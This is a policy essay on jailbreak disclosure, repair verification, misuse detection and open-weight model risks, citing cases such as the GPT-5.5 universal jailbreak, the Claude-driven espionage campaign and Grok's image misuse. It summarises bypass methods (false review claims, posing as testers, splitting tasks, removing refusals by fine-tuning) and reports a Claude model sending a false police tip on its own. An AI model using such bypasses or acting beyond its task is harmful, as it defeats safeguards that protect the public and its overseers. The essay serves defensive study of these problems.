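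The records for jailbreaks are vaguer. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The teams met about weekly, and OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules, or training its classifiers further. The Institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers set off so many alarms while developing an attack that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing it. OpenAI gives no dates for the individual repairs.

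Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an early classifier that let harmful content through if the text falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched that weakness. Another finding was a universal jailbreak that disguised whole conversations. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the jailbreak. A redesign is the better response to such a finding, but it takes longer, so a developer that promised to close every report within a week would have a reason to choose the patch.

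### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

The clearest example of a repair that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm involves GPT-5.5. Before launching the model in April 2026, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer hacking requests. The model was good enough at hacking for its safeguards to matter. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

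OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured.

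The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the problem in the deployed version instead. If that version was faulty, the public may have had bad safeguards, whereas a fault only in the testers' copy would mean the public may have had good safeguards that no outsider had checked. OpenAI knows which version it sent, so its wording is probably more precise, although it also makes the company look better.

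The system card also says that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks from OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns. The card describes those campaigns separately from the Institute's work, so the Institute's jailbreak may not have been among the attacks that OpenAI retried. The card doesn't give dates for the jailbreak, the changes or the failed check. Without outside confirmation of the repair, the time to fix had not ended when the card came out on 23 April.

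OpenAI could have sent a corrected copy and waited for the result before launching. The company says defenders benefit from the model too, and waiting would have delayed that benefit. But six hours is less than one working day, and repeating a known attack normally takes less time than inventing it.

Under the same arrangement, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported, and that the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say that the Institute confirmed the fixes.

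OpenAI retested old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, a practice software engineers call regression testing. None of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks produced a successful exploit on the benchmark OpenAI used. Four private red teams found no new jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then worked to block. The system card lists only these four teams and the nonprofit SecureBio as outside testers of Astra's safeguards, and none of them is a government body.

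### What it takes to check a fix

The simplest check is to repeat the original attack, but a few failures prove little. Suppose a tester tries a repaired jailbreak n times and it never works. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a company tries an attack ten times, sees it fail each time, and declares it fixed, the attack could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to about 5.8% after 50 failed attempts and about 1% after 300.

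The tester also has to use the same system and settings as the public, a requirement the GPT-5.5 check did not meet. The tester should then try variants of the attack and some harmless requests.

OpenAI published a check of one repair to GPT-5.6 that is unusually informative because it measures what an attacker could accomplish instead of whether the model gave a forbidden answer. When OpenAI switched off blocking, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further changes. The check covers only one attack, and OpenAI carried out both the repair and the test.

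CAISI did check Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 from outside, but the public learned the verdict from Anthropic.

### Publish or stay silent?

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer patches it gives every reader a working attack. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much looser NDAs, agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe.

Keeping a report secret may let the developer take its time, because customers, governments and rival developers can't respond to a weakness they haven't heard about. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't guarantee to act. Secrecy can also fail, because some researchers will post their findings anyway if they dislike the terms. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak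 on the black market.

Whether publishing a jailbreak does more harm than keeping it secret depends largely on who else knows about it, and neither the researcher nor the developer can usually tell. In the invented example from the first section, a public bypass added 580 successful misuse attempts a day. If publication frightens the developer into repairing it in three days, the total is 1,740 extra successes. If the jailbreak is instead kept secret, and the few people who found it independently add 20 successes a day, the developer could take 87 days to repair it before secrecy did as much harm as publication. But if criminals are already trading it and adding 290 successes a day, secrecy does as much harm after six days.

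Under the usual compromise in software security, whoever finds a flaw stays silent for a fixed period, often a few months, while the developer repairs it, and can then publish. Copying this rule exactly would be risky for jailbreaks, because a published technique may help attackers find variants even after the developer has blocked the original. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair or once the period ends. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This seems right, because the severity of a jailbreak and the dates of its report and repair would let the public judge a developer's speed while giving attackers almost nothing to use.

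### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Even for a researcher with no NDA, reporting a jailbreak that works on several models is slow. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Each organisation asks for different information, and a report to one does not speed up a report to another.

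*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a proposal by 34 authors in March 2025 for a shared system with common reporting standards, a body to coordinate reports, and protection for researchers. Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of such a system, on 1 July 2026. The person reporting a flaw fills in between six and about 30 fields, depending on earlier answers. The software then produces a standard report and suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get it. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so users still have to deliver the file to most recipients themselves.

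Reports can reach developers through Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, whose files Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh used to study break-ins. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says the centre's experts review each report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure to the affected companies. The centre has done this for software since 1988.

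Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation that goes further by accepting reports all year, checking senders' identities, and grading every jailbreak by the same criteria. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a deadline for repairs. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long each repair took. Evidence on repair times now comes almost entirely from companies describing their own successes, and these statistics would fill its largest gap.

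A clearing house would be an obvious target for theft because it would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models. Every report would also pass through another queue before reaching an engineer, so an urgent finding might arrive later than it would through direct contact. Membership would be voluntary, so developers could ignore the clearing house. It could avoid most of the delay by sending each report to the developers on arrival and grading it afterwards. The risk of theft is harder to remove, though the clearing house could delete the full prompts once every affected developer had confirmed a fix.

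### Do incident-reporting laws cover jailbreaks?

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents, but the duties depend mostly on harm.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
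| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by a developer losing control of a model. The only kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A person tricking a model with a prompt doesn't fit that description. California must also let the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but this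 would not have helped Barton-Cooper, whose jailbreak had harmed nobody.

The EU code likewise covers incidents that cause serious harm or a serious breach of security. If criminals used a jailbreak to shut down a hospital network, the developer would have to report it once it learned that its model was involved. A red-teamer who finds the same jailbreak and tells only the developer has caused no such incident. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak would therefore probably not have triggered any of these reporting deadlines, even if the Institute had found it after the launch.

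New York came closest to covering jailbreaks. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might have met that test. Later amendments brought the Act's definition of a safety incident close to California's.

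Reporting every jailbreak would overwhelm regulators, given that 0DIN alone counted 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8. A duty to report only universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects would produce far fewer reports, and regulators would hear of a weakness before anyone used it to cause harm. Such a duty would need an agreed severity scale and deadlines for both the report and the repair. None of the three sets of rules gives a developer a fixed number of days to block a jailbreak or requires it to reply to the person who reported one.

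## How much misuse happens before monitoring catches it?

Developers have often stopped misuse only after much of the harm was done. Users of xAI's Grok made an estimated three million sexualised images in the 11 days after an image-editing feature launched, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude to steal data by the time Anthropic noticed. The usual delay before misuse is detected is unknown, because published accounts seldom include the date it began. Many of the documented cases didn't depend on a new jailbreak, and they don't show that misuse peaks just after a model's release.

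### Blocking a request and reviewing the logs

A classifier that blocks requests has to return a result while the user waits, and its input is usually a single conversation. Log review happens later and can compare many conversations and accounts, so it can find patterns that aren't visible in any single request.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. A classifier that checks each prompt separately may block 299 out of 300 and still fail, but anyone who looks at the whole series will notice 300 nearly identical requests from the same account.

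The developer can do this only if it keeps the requests and answers. Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to that model and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. Anthropic already kept data from consumer accounts. By default its staff can't read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

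A reviewer can also look back only 30 days. In the hypothetical case from the first section, an analyst discovers on day 20 that an account committed fraud on day 3. With zero retention, the analyst would have no records to check. With 30-day retention, the evidence would last until day 33, so an analyst who learned of the technique on day 40 would find it gone unless something had already flagged the account.

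Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how staff reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biology research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from the retention rule after businesses in regulated industries complained. Under the replacement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems will scan it and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and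 Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

Anthropic has temporarily given up most of its ability to connect suspicious requests from those customers across sessions. The risk is probably modest if the customers are well-run banks, but thieves steal credentials from well-run companies too. The new system should help in that case, since the customer wants to catch the thief. It will be weaker if the customer's staff who receive the warning are the ones misusing the model.

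### Grok's image editor

Nobody had to search private logs to find the misuse of Grok, because Grok posted the sexualised images publicly on the social network X. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the dates of the image feature's launch and the two main restrictions. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists most of the steps taken by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

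| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The image-editing feature launches |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users |
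| 3 February | Ofcom concludes that it can't include xAI in the investigation |
| February and March | Ofcom tests X and Grok using its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting |

The estimate of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group counted 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the full set gives about three million. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared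 to show children, which suggests about 23,000 in the full set.

The sample is large enough that sampling error in the main estimate is only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children rests on far fewer images, and its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for mistakes in classifying the images. Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, so the three million images can't be treated as a count of victims.

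The New York Times (2026) made a separate, deliberately conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. These images made up 41% of posts. The estimate is compatible with the higher figure because it covered nine days and left out men and children.

RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, so X must have known about the problem by then. At the CCDH's average rate, users would have made about 1.9 million sexualised images by that date. X took another nine days to announce that Grok would stop undressing real people. The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the regulator's pressure mattered.

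Restricting the feature to paying users reduced the number of people who could make such images, but those users could still do everything they could before. The 14 January rule addressed the behaviour itself, and X and xAI also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. These measures did not remove images that users had already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January, and that anyone with the direct web address could still open images from deleted posts.

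Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. But the law limits what Ofcom can do about images made by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains. Ofcom is therefore examining whether X dealt with the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network, rather than whether xAI should have released the tool in that state. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can make a final one. The investigation was still open in October, nine months after it began.

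### The 2025 espionage campaign

The espionage campaign was much harder to detect. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group built a system around Claude Code. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their system divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

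Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, only after sustained activity revealed it. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In at least one, Claude had searched a technology company's databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value.

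Anthropic's investigation took ten days, but Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the attackers could have gone unnoticed for days or months. Even a one-day delay in detection could give an attacker working at Claude's speed enough time to finish a theft. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to get from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, and two to six hours to copy and analyse a database.

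Banning the accounts may not have ended the harm. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams access to the victims' networks, and those teams may not have needed Claude. The attackers' main difficulty was that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### How long misuse lasts before a ban

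Anthropic's 2026 report covers dozens of accounts and operations but gives no typical time from first misuse to ban, though it includes durations for a few cases. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen Claude access key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain with Claude's help. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

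These figures show how long the misuse lasted, but not when Anthropic first suspected it. The company might have noticed some of these users early and spent time identifying their other accounts. Stolen keys make detection harder because the requests appear to come from a paying customer. The activist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic would blend in with the key owners' traffic.

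The dates in another case imply a longer delay. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. If the agency was already using Claude by then, at least 11 weeks passed before Anthropic banned it, because the report covers operations that Anthropic stopped from December onwards. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, but the harm was small because most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little attention.

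Attackers who break into computer systems can do far more damage in that time. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At that pace, a monitoring team that took a day to react would have been too late to protect the first victim, though it could have protected later ones.

Developers sometimes act before harm occurs. When a company was building a tool to profile Iranian social media users, Anthropic banned the company while the project was still a pilot. Google reported in May 2026 that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

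Outside tips can lead developers to misuse they might otherwise miss. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political accounts in Kenya, and a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries alerted it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of Cambodian scammers that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A developer sees a scammer's drafts and the messaging service sees the victims' complaints, so each may recognise a scam that the other would miss.

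A ban may stop misuse only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. If banned users can return this easily, the time from first misuse to first ban understates how long the misuse goes on.

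Detection can also be slow when nobody intends any misuse. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the delay occurred even though Anthropic was running the model itself and no customer's privacy agreement prevented it from checking what the model had done. Logs are of little use if nobody looks for the right thing in them. Anthropic keeps unflagged customer data from Fable 5 for only one month, so if a customer's agent had sent the tip, the record might have disappeared before anyone looked.

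### Did the misuse need a jailbreak?

In several of the best-documented cases, users got what they wanted through ordinary access. Others used simple tricks that were already familiar.

| Case | How users got help | Bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok images | They asked for the edits | No |
| Dating apps run by a Chinese company | They gave Claude instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | No |
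| Redesign of toxins | They asked for help that the biology classifier wasn't meant to block | No |
| 2025 espionage campaign | They posed as security testers and split up the work | Yes, with familiar tricks |
| Iranian malware | They split the work into requests that looked harmless | Yes, with a familiar trick |
| Chinese surveillance report | They tried again after Claude refused | Yes, with a simple rewording |
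| Virology platform | They sent requests that Claude would refuse to a rival's more permissive model | Not of Claude |

The dating apps show why blocking can fail without a jailbreak. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages and believed everyone on the apps was human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Each conversation looked like harmless role-play because it showed neither the payments nor the deception. A reviewer could discover the fraud only by looking at the operation as a whole.

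The user in the Iranian case bypassed Claude's safeguards with a fairly simple method. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into smaller tasks and spread them over shorter sessions. Blocking a particular wording would do little against this method, since each request might be one a legitimate programmer would make.

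Some criminals rely on jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own AI model, runs on jailbroken commercial models. These examples don't show what share of all misuse depends on jailbreaks.

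That share matters for the exposure formula because when a system allows a harmful request from the start, the success rate is high on the first day and no jailbreak report will bring it down. X allowed the Grok images until it changed its rules, and the dating apps continued until Anthropic banned the accounts. Faster patching would have made little difference to either.

### Is misuse concentrated just after launch?

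The Grok case is the clearest example of misuse soon after a launch, but it involved a new feature rather than a new model. It also can't show how quickly interest would have faded without restrictions, because the CCDH's count ends the day before the first one.

Anthropic's cases include plenty of misuse of older models. For two of the users involved, weak safeguards mattered more than having the newest model. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, and moved to Haiku 4.5, another of Anthropic's weaker models, after Sonnet 4 was retired. Anthropic says its classifiers had kept this work off its stronger models. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, then gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it considered their safeguards weaker.

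Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that Fable 5's safeguards worked. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 65 days by the end of August, so Anthropic might not yet have discovered misuse that takes weeks to detect. The company also chose the cases for being notable or new, so they aren't a representative sample.

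To show whether the first weeks after a release are more dangerous, developers would have to publish weekly figures for confirmed misuse cases per million requests. They would also have to date each case by when the misuse happened and revise the early figures as they found older cases. Otherwise, slow monitoring would make every launch look safer than it was.

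## Why can open-weight models not be patched after release?

A developer can publish a better-guarded version of an open-weight model, but it can't update or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Its last chance to prevent misuse is therefore before it publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the open release of models with dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

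### What the developer gives up

Once people run a model themselves, the developer can no longer rely on logs, bans or classifiers, and the only safeguard left is the model's trained refusals. These are part of the weights, which users can change by training the model further (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the work that went into the original model, and it can remove the refusals without damaging what the model knows. OpenAI confirmed this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that extra training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its score on a difficult science test.

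Users hardly need to alter some leading open-weight models to get around their safeguards. When the Institute tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese models in mid-2026, safeguards rarely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

### How soon do uncensored derivatives appear?

An uncensored derivative is a copy of a model whose refusals someone has removed. Once it is uploaded, usually to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, anyone can download it instead of removing the refusals themselves. This is the open-weight equivalent of the scripting stage in the life of a software flaw, when people without much skill can start using an attack.

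Nobody appears to have published a systematic record of how many days pass between a model's release and its first uncensored derivative. For Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, the gap was at most about six months. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious AI services published that January, found that a service called FreedomGPT ran on an uncensored derivative of Llama 2. The derivative probably appeared much sooner, since someone had to build the service and the researchers had to find it.

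For the models of 2025 and 2026, the best evidence is the rate at which people produce uncensored derivatives. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Until late 2025, making one usually took some knowledge of a model's inner workings, and people published about 89 a month. Then a publicly available tool reduced the process to a single command. In November 2025, people used it to make 132 uncensored models, more than half of that month's total. Over the four and a half months after the tool's release, people published an average of about 338 a month by any method.

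One uploader used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. At that pace, a popular new model could have an uncensored derivative within a day or two of release, if the tool can handle it. 10a Labs doesn't report this interval for gpt-oss or any other model, but it shouldn't be difficult to measure because Hugging Face dates every upload.

Alibaba's Qwen models are a common starting point for uncensored versions. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and four-fifths of the Chinese entries came from the Qwen family. DeepSeek's models also appear often. The largest models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi series, probably attract fewer hobbyists because they don't fit on a home computer. The most popular size range was 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 41% of all entries.

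The number of people who use these models is harder to estimate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise the average, and even the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads. The total also isn't a count of users, because one person can download a model many times. The two studies' counts of models aren't fully comparable either, because the researchers searched in different ways and 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier whose decisions nobody checked by hand.

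Deleting a derivative from Hugging Face may not take it out of circulation, because other users compress derivatives to run on ordinary computers and republish them, on average 2.4 times each. Many of these copies end up on other sites. 10a Labs concludes that taking down a derivative hardly reduces the supply, but the copies are unevenly distributed. One uploader's 192 derivatives led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Taking down a derivative that nobody has copied could still work.

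Acting against the people who republish models might achieve more, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts, which had published 936 of the compressed copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but copies of those models are still circulating, according to 10a Labs.

Many people want uncensored models for legal purposes, such as erotic fiction or security work. But 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that modified versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

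In a study by Sokhansanj (2025) that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. If people made 1,000 misuse attempts a day with such models and the bypass never closed, the exposure formula gives about 22,000 successes in a month and 270,000 in a year. The hosted model in the first section's example faced the same number of attempts, but its developer closed the bypass on day 8, and the month's total was 4,660. Delaying the first uncensored derivative by ten days would prevent about 7,400 successes, a small part of the year's total. The total stops growing only when people lose interest, most likely because a better open model has come out.

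### Attacking the model before release

Since a developer can't respond to misuse after release, it has to estimate in advance what attackers could do with the weights. Checking whether the model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, because attackers will remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues instead simulated an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

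OpenAI's researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. After removing its refusals, they trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they gave it expert questions and practice with a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

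OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss.

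OpenAI's hosted model o3 was below the High level. The altered model beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model was about as good as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

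The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfavourable to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model this extra training. A more serious limitation is that they tested it with the best methods OpenAI had in 2025, but anyone who kept a copy of the weights can apply the methods of 2027. OpenAI also had an interest in being able to release the model. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, because the company published only an outline of its training to avoid instructing attackers.

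Outsiders can test a model early if the developer offers a hosted version before releasing the weights. On 23 July 2026, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers, among other things, how well the model turns known software flaws into working attacks. The weights were due at the end of that month. A week may be long enough to warn defenders but is too short to retrain a model, so testing meant to change the release has to start much earlier.

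### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. In tamper-resistant training, the developer takes a model that has already learned from its main body of text and tries to suppress its dangerous abilities in a way that fine-tuning won't easily reverse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. This is very little work for an attacker, because each step is one small adjustment to the weights.

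Filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns from them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the remaining data. Filtering cut accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and left useful abilities intact. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 55%, the cut would lower the score to 45%, and much of the dangerous knowledge would remain.

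Filtering training data stands up better to attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the University of Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models without biology text that could help with weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text).

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand training steps takes only about $50 of rented computer time. They add that the attacker would also need a suitable set of training documents, which may not be easy to find, and that some attackers lack the skill to fine-tune a model at all. For a language model, then, the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of assembling the data the developer filtered out.

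That difficulty may be much smaller for specialised biology models. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and they help biologists predict properties such as the effect of a mutation. Developers typically release these models openly, and the Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some people have cited data filtering as a reason this is safe.

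Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the Institute, tested that reasoning in work published in October 2026. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins had more effect on the larger models. Unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations better as they got bigger. The filtered models kept 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% (uncertainty range 13% to 60%) for viral ones. Most of the damage was to predictions about one family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families were almost unaffected.

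The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences, which restored almost all of their performance. This took between $47 and $79 of computer time for the largest model. At the same prices, it would cost roughly $15 for a model with 650 million parameters. The cost rises with model size, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to deter a state or a well-funded criminal group. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that wouldn't matter to someone interested only in viruses.

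Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Scale AI, which studied Evo 2 with Princeton University and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers anyway and that common techniques can recover it.

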